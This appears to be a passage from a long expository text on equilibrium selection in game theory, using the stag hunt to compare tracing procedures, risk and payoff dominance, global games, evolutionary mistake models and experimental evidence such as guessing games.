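where p₋ᵢ is the prior about the other players. At t = 0 players respond only to the prior, and at t = 1 they are playing the original game. The procedure finds the equilibrium at t = 0 and follows it as t rises. One can think of t as the players' confidence in the plan they have reached so far.

With a prior of 1/3 on stag, a hunter at t = 0 expects 4/3 from stag and 7/3 from hare, so both plan to hunt hares. For larger t, stag yields 4(1 − t)/3 and hare yields 2t + 7(1 − t)/3. Hare yields 1 + t more than stag, so neither hunter changes plan and the path ends at the equilibrium in which both hunt hares. The product rule selects the same equilibrium.

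Other priors can make a hunter change plans. Suppose the prior gives the row player a probability of 0.5 of choosing stag and the column player 0.8. At first the row player plans to hunt stag, expecting the column player to do the same, while the column player plans to hunt hares. As t rises, each gives more weight to the other's actual plan. If the other's plan stayed the same, the row player would switch to hare at t = 1/6 and the column player would switch to stag at t = 1/3. The row player switches first, after which both plan to hunt hares and neither has a reason to change.

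If the second probability is 1 instead of 0.8, both hunters want to switch at t = 1/3. The path then splits into three branches, one leading to each equilibrium, and the linear procedure gives no answer. Harsanyi and Selten therefore added a logarithmic version, in which player i's payoff includes the extra term

ε(1 − t)αᵢ Σ ln sᵢ(a),

where the sum is over the player's actions and αᵢ is a constant that depends on the scale of the payoffs. The logarithm of a very small probability is a large negative number, so players always use every action at least a little. This gives a single starting point and a single path to follow, and the solution is the limit as ε shrinks to zero. In the example it is the mixed equilibrium. Stephen Schanuel and colleagues found gaps in the original construction in 1991 and repaired them. They also confirmed that the two versions agree whenever the linear one gives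 an answer, which it does for almost every prior.

### Which criterion should come first

In 1988 Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, so their solution of the stag hunt is the stag pair. They also chose the better equilibrium in a much riskier version, which they discussed at length. *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) gives its payoffs, which are the same as in Aumann's game. The product of the two players' losses from deviating is 1 at the better equilibrium and 49 at the safer one.

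The usual argument for payoff dominance is that players who could talk would agree on the better equilibrium, so they should be able to reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, reply that this comes close to assuming that the players are rational as a group. They also doubt that the better equilibrium is always the natural one. For example, a bet might pay you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and cost you $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both be better off if you both accepted, but many people would hesitate, even after talking to the stranger.

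Harsanyi and Selten knew that their case for payoff dominance was weak. In a postscript they considered Aumann's argument that a promise to hunt the stag carries no information, and concluded that talking might not help. They wrote that someone who thinks payoff dominance is essential to rationality "must explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". Payoff dominance is then a further postulate, which the other three do not support.

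Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, argues that payoff dominance gives an individual no reason to act even when there is no risk. Suppose two players get 6 each if both choose high, 3 each if both choose low, and nothing otherwise. High is the better choice only for a player who has reason to expect the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position. Colman also rejects the assumption that each player can start by treating the other's two choices as equally likely. High would then be best, so each could predict that the other would choose it, which contradicts the assumption.

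The second part of this argument also applies to risk dominance, because the prior used there is false by the time the hunters have finished reasoning. Harsanyi and Selten can answer that the prior is provisional and that the tracing procedure is meant to replace it, but the equilibrium the procedure reaches still depends on the prior it starts from. In the stag hunt, a prior of 0.7 on stag for both hunters would lead to the stag pair. The case for risk dominance is therefore only as good as the case for treating all values of z as equally likely, and players who know something about each other have no reason to do that.

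Payoff dominance also has a problem with three or more players. In an example from van Damme, the third player can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or let the other two play. Those two can then coordinate on an outcome that gives all three players 2, or on one that gives the two of them 3 and the third player nothing. The equilibrium that gives everyone 2 payoff-dominates the one in which the third player ends the game. But if players persuade each other to choose whatever is better for them, the first two will settle on the outcome that gives them 3, and the third player should foresee this and end the game.

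Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, gave up payoff dominance altogether. Pulford and colleagues explain, much as Colman would, that he did so because the principle does not give players a reason for their choice. The new theory measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. It compares all the equilibria at once, whereas the 1988 theory compares them in pairs.

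For players who reason separately about a game they have never seen, Harsanyi's later position seems more consistent. Payoff dominance requires them to trust one another but provides no basis for that trust. This does not show that people will choose the hare pair, which has to be tested by experiment.

### More than two hunters

With more hunters, even theorists who rely only on risk disagree. Suppose each of n hunters gets x, a number between 0 and 1, for hunting hares. A hunter who hunts the stag gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise. Van Damme and Carlsson compare three ways of measuring the risk.

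Harsanyi and Selten assume that each hunter expects the others to all choose stag or all choose hare. This leads to a prior of 1 − x on stag for each hunter. Each hunter then treats the others' choices as independent, so stag is worthwhile if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x.

Güth and Bernd Kalkofen proposed a rival theory in 1989, based on resistance. A player's resistance at one equilibrium against another is the largest probability with which the others could switch to the second before the player would want to switch too. They assumed that each opponent switches independently. In the stag hunt, a player's resistance is then 1 − x^(1/(n−1)) at the stag equilibrium and x^(1/(n−1)) at the hare equilibrium. Resistance is greater at the stag equilibrium only if x is below (1/2)ⁿ⁻¹.

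Güth separately proposed reducing the problem to a game between two hunters, each of whom assumes that everyone else will do what the other hunter does. The number of hunters then makes no difference.

The table shows how much hares can be worth before each theory abandons the stag.

| Hunters | Güth | Harsanyi and Selten | Güth and Kalkofen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
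| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.002 |

A hunt that fails if any one of ten people stays away ought to be riskier than one that needs only two, so Güth's rule looks wrong here, and he recognized that it might miss strategic aspects. Choosing between the other two rules is harder because they differ over whether a hunter should expect the others to act alike, and the payoffs don't determine the answer.

### Cycles, dominated strategies and duplicates

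Other objections arise with only two players. Van Damme (1990), in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, constructed a symmetric game for which the theories give different solutions. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoff matrix is its transpose.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
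| **C** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

D is never better than A and sometimes worse, so one can delete D. Once D is gone, A is never better than B and sometimes worse, so one can delete A. One can then delete B, because it is never better than C and sometimes worse. Only C is left, and it gives each player a payoff of 1.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure begins with mistakes, and these make a difference. Against an opponent who means to play A, the actions A and B pay almost the same, but A does better if the opponent plays D by accident. This tips the balance, so the A pair becomes a strict equilibrium. The B pair becomes strict for a similar reason, and the C pair already was. The procedure then has three candidates:

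- With payoff dominance first, the solution is A, which pays 3 each.
- With risk dominance alone, there is a cycle. B dominates A, because leaving the A pair for B costs almost nothing. C dominates B for the same reason. But A dominates C, because a player loses 3 by leaving the A pair for C and only 1 by leaving the C pair for A. Harsanyi and Selten break such a cycle by looking for the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play each candidate. That is B, which pays 5/3 on average, while A and C pay 1.
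- Güth and Kalkofen's theory takes account of how strongly one equilibrium dominates another. It selects the equilibrium whose strongest rival offers the least resistance, relative to its own. The ratio grows without limit for A and B as mistakes become rare. For C it is only (3/4)² ÷ (1/4)² = 9, so C is the solution.

Güth and Kalkofen's theory succeeds here partly by luck. If the payoff to B against itself is 1 instead of 2, the B pair is no longer an equilibrium, and A risk-dominates the only other candidate, C. All three theories then select A, although repeated deletion still leaves only C.

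How much this matters depends on one's view of repeated deletion, which van Damme considers open to dispute. A player can end up deleting a strategy solely because of an opponent's strategy that is itself deleted later. In two-player games, the 1988 solution at least never uses a strategy that is dominated in the original game.

The dependence on how the analyst lists the strategies is harder to excuse. Suppose one hunter is always better off at home but might go to the north wood or the south wood by mistake. A second hunter wants to be wherever the first one goes. If the analyst lists going north by road and going north by the path as separate strategies, going north by mistake becomes twice as likely as going south, and the theory selects the equilibrium in which the second hunter goes north. Listing two ways of going south instead has the opposite effect. The procedure merges duplicate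 strategies, but only after it has assigned probabilities to the mistakes. Van Damme gives a similar example, which conflicts with the third postulate if one thinks that a second name for a strategy isn't part of a game's structure.

### Following the path by computer

Players can share a theory only if they can work out what it recommends. In the stag hunt this takes a few lines of arithmetic. But *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proved that finding the equilibrium the linear tracing procedure selects is PSPACE-complete in general, even with two players. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

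In the building that illustrates PPAD, any dead end counts as a solution, but the tracing procedure must find the one reached from the front door. Anyone can quickly check that a proposed solution is an equilibrium, but nobody knows a quick way to check that it lies at the end of the right path. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) reports the same difficulty for equilibria found by the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic path-following method for two-player games.

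Goldberg and colleagues also studied the wider family of methods that includes tracing, and constructed examples where the path turns back exponentially many times, so that t falls as well as rises. Such a path is hard to interpret as growing confidence. Like the results on finding any equilibrium, these examples are worst cases, but Harsanyi and Selten meant their theory to apply to every game.

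The choice of path matters as well as its starting point. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, study games in which players get nothing unless they all choose the same action. At the start of their path, a logarithmic term outweighs the payoffs, so players choose every action equally often. The payoffs then gain weight. With two players, the path leads to the action for which the sum of the square roots of the players' payoffs is largest.

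Suppose the two players get 16 and 1 if both choose action A, and 5 each if both choose action B. The sums of square roots are 5 and about 4.5, so Dong and Zhang's path leads to A. The products of the losses are 16 and 25, so B is risk-dominant. The linear procedure also leads to B if it starts from the same equal probabilities, because the first player switches from A to B before the second would switch from B to A. Dong and Zhang show that their square-root rule can fail with three players, where a more complicated index replaces it.

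Algorithms not designed as theories of equilibrium selection also select equilibria. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, compared standard methods on two-player zero-sum games that have a continuum of equilibria. One method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, pulls each new strategy towards a reference strategy that it occasionally updates. Another, CFR⁺, adjusts to accumulated regrets and outputs an average of the strategies it has used.

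Leal generated 180 random games with known equilibria by adding one to three safe actions, each worth exactly the value of the game, to a small game with a single mixed equilibrium. Regularized Nash Dynamics and CFR⁺ both converged in 162 of them. Regularized Nash Dynamics always found the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out one, while CFR⁺ reached a less spread-out one in 94 per cent of cases. In a simplified form of poker, the first player bluffed 18 per cent of the time under Regularized Nash Dynamics and about 7 per cent under CFR⁺. Changing the initial reference strategy changed the equilibrium that Regularized Nash Dynamics found, much as the equilibrium reached by the tracing procedure depends on the prior.

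In these games, the choice of equilibrium matters little. Every equilibrium has the same value against a perfect opponent, and payoffs differed by less than 0.02 against the flawed opponents Leal tried. The equilibria of a zero-sum game are also interchangeable, so two players who use different algorithms will still be in equilibrium with each other. In a stag hunt, players who use different algorithms might choose strategies from different equilibria, leaving one to hunt the stag alone.

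## How small uncertainties and mistakes select an equilibrium

Players who share a theory of selection will reach the same equilibrium, but strangers may not share one. Another approach needs no shared theory. It adds a little uncertainty about the payoffs, or a small chance of mistakes, to the game. The altered game may have only one prediction even when the original has several equilibria. If that prediction stays the same as the uncertainty or the chance of mistakes shrinks towards zero, it selects an equilibrium of the original game.

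### Hunters who are slightly unsure about the hares

Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which the payoffs are random and each player observes them with a small error. Van Damme illustrates the idea with a family of stag hunts, in which x measures the value of hares.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, x + 1 |
| **Hare** | x + 1, 0 | x, x |

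The usual stag hunt has x = 2. If x is below 0, stag is better whatever the other hunter does, and if x is above 3, hare is. If x is between 0 and 3, both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria. At first the hunters think every value of x from −1 to 4 is equally likely. Each then estimates x with an error of at most ε, and the two errors are independent.

If a hunter expects the other to choose stag with probability a, stag yields 4a and hare yields x + a, so hare is better if x is above 3a. The hunters can now reason from both ends:

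1. A hunter whose estimate is above 3 chooses hare, whatever they expect of the other.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other therefore chooses stag with probability at most 1/2, which makes hare better whenever x is above 3/2. So this hunter chooses hare, and so does one whose estimate is slightly below 3.
3. The boundary above which both hunters choose hare has now fallen. The same reasoning applies at the new boundary and keeps lowering it until it reaches 3/2.
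4. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 chooses stag. By the same reasoning in reverse, this boundary rises until it also reaches 3/2.

If x is 2 and ε is less than 1/2, both estimates are above 3/2 and both hunters choose hare. The hare pair is also risk-dominant when x is above 3/2, because a hunter then loses more by leaving the hare pair (x) than by leaving the stag pair (3 − x). Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in two-player, two-action games generally, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink to zero.

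If ε is 0.1, a hunter whose estimate is 2 knows that x is between 1.9 and 2.1, and therefore that the stag pair is an equilibrium and better for both. But the hunter can't rule out that the other has a slightly higher estimate and thinks the first may have an even higher one, and so on up to values at which hare is better whatever the other hunter does. The first round of this reasoning lowers the boundary from 3 to about 2.86, and it takes fourteen rounds to bring it below 2. Smaller errors shorten each step and so require more rounds. In their work on stag hunts, van Damme and Carlsson admit that Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who first told the story, credited the hunters with much less rationality. His hunters leave their posts for any passing hare, without thinking about the next day.

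The reasoning also has to start from extreme payoffs. If both hunters know that x is never above 2.5, there is no value of x at which hare is better whatever the other hunter does, so always choosing stag remains an equilibrium.

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the method to currency crises in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). Speculators who sell a currency profit if enough others sell to make the government give up its exchange rate, and lose money otherwise. If they all know exactly how strong the economy is, there may be one equilibrium in which everyone sells and another in which nobody does. If each has a slightly different estimate, there is a single threshold of economic strength below which the currency falls. Because economists then know which equilibrium to expect, they can work out how a policy affects the risk of a crisis. MIT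 OpenCourseWare lecture slides credit the paper with leading to a large applied literature.

### Other small uncertainties select other actions

Van Damme and Carlsson's result depends on the hunters being unsure about the same thing. They contrast it with a case closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter has a small, independent chance of meeting a hare too tempting to ignore. If that chance is 1 in 100, a hunter who meets no such hare expects the other to hunt stag with probability 0.99. This is well above the 2/3 needed to make hunting stag worthwhile, so hunting stag together remains an equilibrium. Harsanyi's model of private information, which explains mixed strategies, also has independent uncertainty and supports every equilibrium in almost all games. Van Damme and Carlsson think the choice between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the context.

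Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) made a more general objection in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They proved that for any rationalizable action, some small change in a player's beliefs makes it the only rationalizable one. A change is small if it hardly affects what the player believes about the payoffs, about the other player's beliefs about them, and so on up to some high level.

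One of their illustrations builds on Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game, which is easy to adapt to the stag hunt. Suppose x is equally likely to be 2 or −1, and only the row hunter learns which. If x is 2, the row hunter's computer automatically sends a message to the column hunter's, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until a message gets lost. Each message has a 60 per cent chance of getting lost.

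1. If x is −1, the row hunter chooses stag, which is then better whatever the column hunter does.
2. A column hunter who has received nothing thinks x is −1 with probability 5/8. Stag is the better choice, because the row hunter chooses it at least that often and hares are worth little on average.
3. A row hunter who knows that x is 2 but has received no confirmation thinks the first message got lost with probability 0.6/0.84, or about 0.71. The column hunter therefore chooses stag with at least that probability, which is above 2/3, so the row hunter chooses stag too.
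4. The same calculation applies to whoever is waiting for the next message, however many have already arrived.

The hunters therefore always choose stag. After a thousand messages, both know that x is 2, both know that the other knows it, and so on through hundreds of levels. But if the alternative value of x were 4 instead of −1, similar reasoning would lead them to always choose hare. An analyst who knew hundreds of levels of the hunters' beliefs still couldn't tell which case applied.

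One may object that this uncertainty isn't small, since the story begins with an even chance that x is not 2. Atsushi Kajii and Morris took this view in 1997, and counted two games as close only if their prior probabilities were close. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that, by this standard, their construction for the risk-dominated action would fail, while the one for the risk-dominant action could still succeed. They reply, much like Aumann's critics, that in many real situations there was no earlier stage at which the players held a common prior. This reply is good when the players are strangers, but weaker when they are speculators who have watched the same economy for years.

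Global games can also favour either equilibrium if the players share some information. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example by Morris and Shin in which each player has an accurate private estimate and a less accurate public one. The players weigh the public estimate heavily because it is a better guide to what the other will do. In the stag hunt, a low enough public forecast of hares could lead both hunters to choose stag, even if their private estimates were close to 2.

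Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions robust to such changes are those that hold for every rationalizable action. Both actions are rationalizable in the stag hunt, so all four pairs of actions remain possible, including the mismatched ones. One hunter's beliefs could make stag the only reasonable choice while the other's made hare the only one. The objection therefore applies to excluding non-equilibria as well as to selecting among equilibria.

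However, their theorem requires that, for each action, the players can't rule out payoffs that would make it best whatever the others do. Penta (2013) argues that this requirement is often unnecessarily demanding, since players may have common knowledge of some facts about the payoffs. The global-games argument gives the hunters a reason to choose hare when they separately estimate the same quantity and have little public information about it, but it doesn't show that rational hunters must choose hare whenever they are slightly unsure.

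### Rare mistakes in a population

When the hunters are uncertain about payoffs, they have to reason about each other at length. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) reach a similar result with players who hardly reason at all.

Suppose ten hunters each choose the best reply to what the whole population did the day before, which is stag if more than 2/3 of the population chose stag, and hare otherwise. Without mistakes, an all-stag population stays that way forever, and so does an all-hare population. Now suppose each hunter, with a small probability ε, does the opposite of what they intended. Seven hunters must choose stag by mistake on the same day to switch an all-hare population to stag, but only four must choose hare by mistake on the same day to switch an all-stag population to hare.

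As ε shrinks, seven simultaneous mistakes become far rarer than four, so the population spends almost all its time hunting hares. If each hunter makes a mistake one day in a hundred, four or more do so on the same day about once in 500,000 days, and seven or more about once in 860 billion days.

However, a population that starts with stag would take nearly 1,400 years on average to change. With a hundred hunters, the change would require 34 simultaneous mistakes and take more than 10⁴¹ days on average. Over a human lifetime, the equilibrium where the hunters started is therefore a much better guide to their behavior than the long-run prediction.

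Glenn Ellison replied in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that change can be much faster when people respond only to their neighbours than in a large, well-mixed population. Suppose the hunters live around a lake and each responds to the two next door. Hare is the better choice if either neighbour chose it, because at most one of the two then chose stag. Two adjacent hunters who choose hare by mistake will therefore both choose it again the next day, and their other neighbours will join them. With ten hunters, hare spreads around the lake within four days. A given pair rarely makes this mistake, but some pair does so about once in a thousand days, and more often if there are more hunters. Stag can't spread this way, because a hunter returns to it only if both neighbours choose it.

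### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Counting mistakes works only if all of them are about equally likely. In *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, Bergin and Lipman (1996) pointed out that this is hard to justify if mistakes represent experiments, an interpretation suggested for many of these models. Hunters who get 4 from the stag already have the highest payoff in the game and so have little reason to experiment, while hunters who get 2 from hares may well do so.

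Suppose the hunters make mistakes with probability ε when they intend to hunt hares and εᵃ when they intend to hunt the stag. The probability of seven mistakes in an all-hare population is then of order ε⁷, and the probability of four in an all-stag population is of order ε⁴ᵃ. The stag pair prevails in the long run if 4a exceeds 7. For example, if stag hunters make a mistake one day in 10,000 and hare hunters one day in 100, the population intends to hunt the stag about 98 per cent of the time.

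The two probabilities must shrink at different speeds for this to work in the limit. If stag hunters made, say, a tenth as many mistakes however small ε became, four mistakes would still be more likely than seven once ε was small enough. Bergin and Lipman proved that suitable mistake rates can bring the population arbitrarily close to any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. The prediction is therefore precise only because of what theorists assume about the rates.

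Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, responded by explaining the mistake rates. In their model, avoiding mistakes takes effort, so people are more careful when they would lose more by making one. A mistake lowers a hunter's payoff by 2 when everyone else chooses hare, but by only 1 when everyone else chooses stag. Hunters therefore make fewer mistakes in the hare population, which restores the selection of hare. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from people's attention to how much they would lose, not from the effort of being careful.

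Careful hunters who might slip compare 2 with 1, while dissatisfied hunters who might experiment compare their current payoffs of 2 and 4. These motives favour opposite equilibria, and the game doesn't determine which is stronger. Applying the theory would require evidence of why people depart from their usual behaviour.

### Three or more hunters

With two hunters, risk dominance, global games and equally likely mistakes all select hare in the standard stag hunt. In each case, the selected action is the best reply to a hunter who is equally likely to choose stag or hare. With more hunters, there are several ways to generalise "equally likely", and the approaches can select different equilibria.

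In the version with n hunters, a hunter who hunts hares gets a safe payoff x, and one who hunts the stag gets 1 if everyone else does too and 0 otherwise. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance favours stag if (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than x. Van Damme and Carlsson show that a global game with independent errors favours stag if 1/n is greater than x.

To see where 1/n comes from, suppose three hunters each estimate x and choose stag if their estimate is below some threshold. A hunter whose estimate is exactly at the threshold is equally likely to have the lowest, middle or highest of the three. The other two both choose stag only if this hunter's estimate is the highest, which has probability 1/3, so the hunter is indifferent if hares are worth 1/3.

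Mistakes in a large population lead to a different answer. If the hunters meet in random groups of three and a share z of them chooses stag, stag is the better choice when z² is above x. Stag is harder to dislodge than hare only if it becomes the better choice at some z below 1/2, so x must be below 1/4. Güth and Kalkofen's theory has the same cut-off.

The table compares the three approaches for three hunters when hares are worth 0.35.

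| Approach | Belief about the other two hunters | Probability that both choose stag | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance | Each independently chooses stag with probability 0.65 | 0.42 | Stag |
| Global game | None, one or both choose stag, with equal probability | 0.33 | Hare |
| Equally likely mistakes | Each independently chooses stag with probability 1/2 | 0.25 | Hare |

The gap widens as the group grows. With ten hunters, the cut-off is 0.10 for global games, 0.18 for risk dominance, and 0.002 for equally likely mistakes.

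This stag hunt is a potential game, like the two-player one, and van Damme notes that the equilibrium selected by the global game maximises the potential function, which is another point in its favour. If the function is 0 when everyone hunts hares, it is 1 − nx when everyone hunts the stag. In the example that is −0.05, so the potential is higher when everyone hunts hares. The selection also changes sensibly when partial success is possible. If two stag hunters could get 0.2 each without the third, hunting the stag would yield 0, 0.2 or 1 with equal probability, and the average of 0.4 is enough to favour stag.

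But in larger games, the selected equilibrium may again depend on the uncertainty. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner's *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* considers games with any number of players and actions in which higher actions by some players encourage higher actions by others. It proves that only one joint strategy survives as the errors vanish, but finds that which one survives may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

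### Logit errors that shrink to zero

Another way to select an equilibrium is to start at λ = 0, where both hunters choose at random, and follow the logit quantal response equilibrium continuously as λ increases and mistakes become rarer.

At the start, each hunter chooses stag half the time, so the expected payoff from hare is 0.5 higher. As λ rises, the hunters respond to this difference by choosing stag less often, which widens it. The path therefore leads to the hare pair and never meets the solutions nearer the stag pair, which exist only when λ is above about 3.1. *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) reports that Theodore Turocy proved in 2005 that the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player, two-action coordination games.

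This selects hare only for hunters who start by choosing at random. If λ is 5 and they already choose stag 99.3 per cent of the time, they can keep doing so. But if λ fell below 3.1 for a while, only the solution near hare would remain, and the hunters would move to it and stay there after λ returned to 5. Osawa cites a 2023 study in which Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues propose using such temporary disturbances to move a population away from an inferior technology.

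Osawa adds a second source of error. People in a large population each see the choices of only k others, treat this sample as representative, and make a logit choice. In the stag hunt, his theorem implies that if k is 3 or less, there is a single equilibrium at every level of logit error, and it approaches universal hare hunting as the logit errors vanish. If k is 4 or more, there are three equilibria once the logit errors are small enough.

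The reason is that the effect of a single hare hunter depends on the sample size. In a sample of two, one hare hunter leaves only half choosing stag, so hare is the better choice. In a sample of three, the share choosing stag is 2/3 and the two actions are tied. In a sample of four, it is 3/4 and stag is still better. Suppose 90 per cent of the population chooses stag and the hunters make no logit errors. With samples of two, a hunter chooses stag only after seeing two stag hunters, which has probability 0.81. If everyone keeps revising, the share choosing stag falls from 90 to 81 per cent, then to 66, then to 43, and eventually to zero. With samples of four, it rises from 90 to about 95 per cent after one round of revision.

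Small samples therefore lead hunters to choose hare without the immense wait for simultaneous mistakes, because sampling errors happen all the time. Better-informed hunters can keep hunting stag, so the selection of hare depends on people knowing rather little about one another.

### Preparing and scouting

Small mistakes can also favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Kuhle (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, supposes that hunters must prepare before they act. Each packs either rabbit nets or equipment for the stag, then inspects the other's equipment from a distance. Either hunter can call off the hunt by making a noise that scares the animals away. They then start again, and the delay slightly reduces the value of their eventual catch.

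Suppose the other hunter normally prepares for hares, but one time in a hundred prepares for the stag by mistake and goes through with it. A hunter who always goes along with hares gets 2.01 on average. The hunter could instead prepare for the stag every time and go ahead only when the other appears to have prepared for it too. If each delay reduces the payoff by 0.1 per cent and the inspections are 99.9 per cent accurate, this plan yields about 3.3 on average. The hare pair is therefore no longer an equilibrium. The stag pair remains one as long as mistakes towards hares happen less than a quarter of the time.

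Kuhle proves that when slips towards stag have a fixed probability, the probability of ending in the stag pair approaches 1 in every equilibrium as inspections become more accurate and delay reduces payoffs less. But the inspections' error rate must be very small compared with the probability of a slip. If inspections are 99 per cent accurate in the example, half of the apparent stag preparations are false alarms, and waiting for one is worth only about 1.9.

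The result also depends on each hunter having a veto. If either can force the hunt to start without a penalty, all three equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt return, because a hunter with nets who sees that the other is ready for the stag can insist on starting and get 3. If the penalty is more than 3, the stag pair is selected again. Kuhle's argument is more convincing for allies who must both agree to launch an attack than for bank depositors, because a depositor can withdraw money without anyone else's consent.

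## Experiments and field data on whether people play equilibria

Testing whether people play equilibria requires knowing their payoffs. An experimenter can set how much money each outcome yields, but not how much a subject values that outcome. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma version of the stag hunt for money, and both choose stag. A hunter who catches hares while the other hunts the stag gets 5, so their choices are not an equilibrium if they care only about the money. But if each would feel guilty about deserting a partner, and the guilt would cancel out 2 of the 5, they are playing the ordinary stag hunt, where both choosing stag is an equilibrium.

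Weibull (2000) argues in *Testing game theory* that many reported refutations of equilibrium have this weakness. In his main example, a proposer divides a sum of money either equally or 90 to 10 in their own favour. The responder can refuse only the unequal split, in which case both get nothing. If people care only about money, the responder will accept 10, so the proposer should offer it. In similar experiments, many proposers offer much more and many responders refuse small shares.

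The prediction assumes that the responder prefers 10 to nothing and acts on that preference, that the proposer knows this, and that the proposer prefers 90 to an equal split and acts on that preference. The experiments show that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Weibull thinks the assumption about the responder's preference is often false. A responder who would rather both players get nothing than accept 10 is playing the subgame perfect equilibrium by refusing.

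A responder's preferences can even depend on what else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher found that responders refused an 80–20 split 44 per cent of the time when the proposer could have offered an equal one, but only 9 per cent of the time when the proposer's alternative was to keep everything. An experimenter therefore can't discover the payoffs just by asking people how they rank sums of money.

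The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the complaint that analysts can explain away any failed equilibrium prediction if they may revise the payoffs after seeing the choices. One remedy is to measure preferences first. Before play, Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2021), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?*, asked subjects to rank the outcomes. Subjects chose equilibrium strategies significantly more often when they learned the other players' rankings. Rau (2021), in *Equilibrium play in preference games*, found that equilibria calculated from such rankings also matched behaviour more often than equilibria calculated from monetary payoffs. So some apparent failures come from using the wrong payoffs. Other experiments use games in which altruism and fairness have little to do with the choice.

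### Guessing games

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel 1995), groups of 15 to 18 students each chose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever was closest to 2/3 of the average won a fixed prize, and the others won nothing. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 67 makes sense. If everyone realises this, no guess above 44 makes sense, and so on down to 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0.

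Nobody guessed 0 in the first round. The average guess was about 37 and the median was 33. In other sessions, where the target was half the average, the average guess was 27 and the median was 17, and again nobody guessed 0. More time and a more experienced audience bring guesses down, but not to 0. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the 2/3 version as a contest in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the average guess was about 19 and the winning guess was 13.

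These guesses refute the prediction that people play the equilibrium, but they don't show that the players reasoned badly. With an average of 37, the winning guess was about 24, and a student who guessed 0 would have lost. A high guess may be sensible for someone who doubts that the others will work out the equilibrium.

The two-player version of the guessing game separates doubt about other people from a failure to reason. With two players, the target is always closer to the lower guess, so 0 can't lose, whatever the other player guesses. Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel found that only about one in ten students chose 0, as did fewer than four in ten of the economists and other professionals they tested at conferences. Doubt about other people therefore explains only part of why players guess above 0.

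Repetition brings guesses much closer to equilibrium. Nagel ran four rounds and announced the results after each one. The median guess fell every round, and by the fourth, more than half the guesses were below 1 in the sessions with a target of half the average. The students seem to have got there by guessing somewhat below the previous average each time, rather than by suddenly seeing the whole argument. This is closer to Nash's mass-action interpretation than to his argument about a known theory of rational play.

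### Levels of reasoning

Level-k models, which Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Nagel developed in the 1990s, explain first guesses by limiting how many steps of reasoning people take. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, usually at random. A level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on.

In the cognitive hierarchy model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player assumes that the others are a mixture of all the lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, and an average level of about 1.5 fits many experiments. With an average of 1.5, a level-2 player thinks that 40 per cent of the others are at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, and so expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. The table gives the guesses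 for a target of 2/3 of the average, ignoring the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

| Level | Level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |

In Nagel's experiment, first-round guesses cluster near 33 and 22, as the level-k model predicts. The cognitive hierarchy model predicts an overall average of about 33, a little lower than the observed 37.

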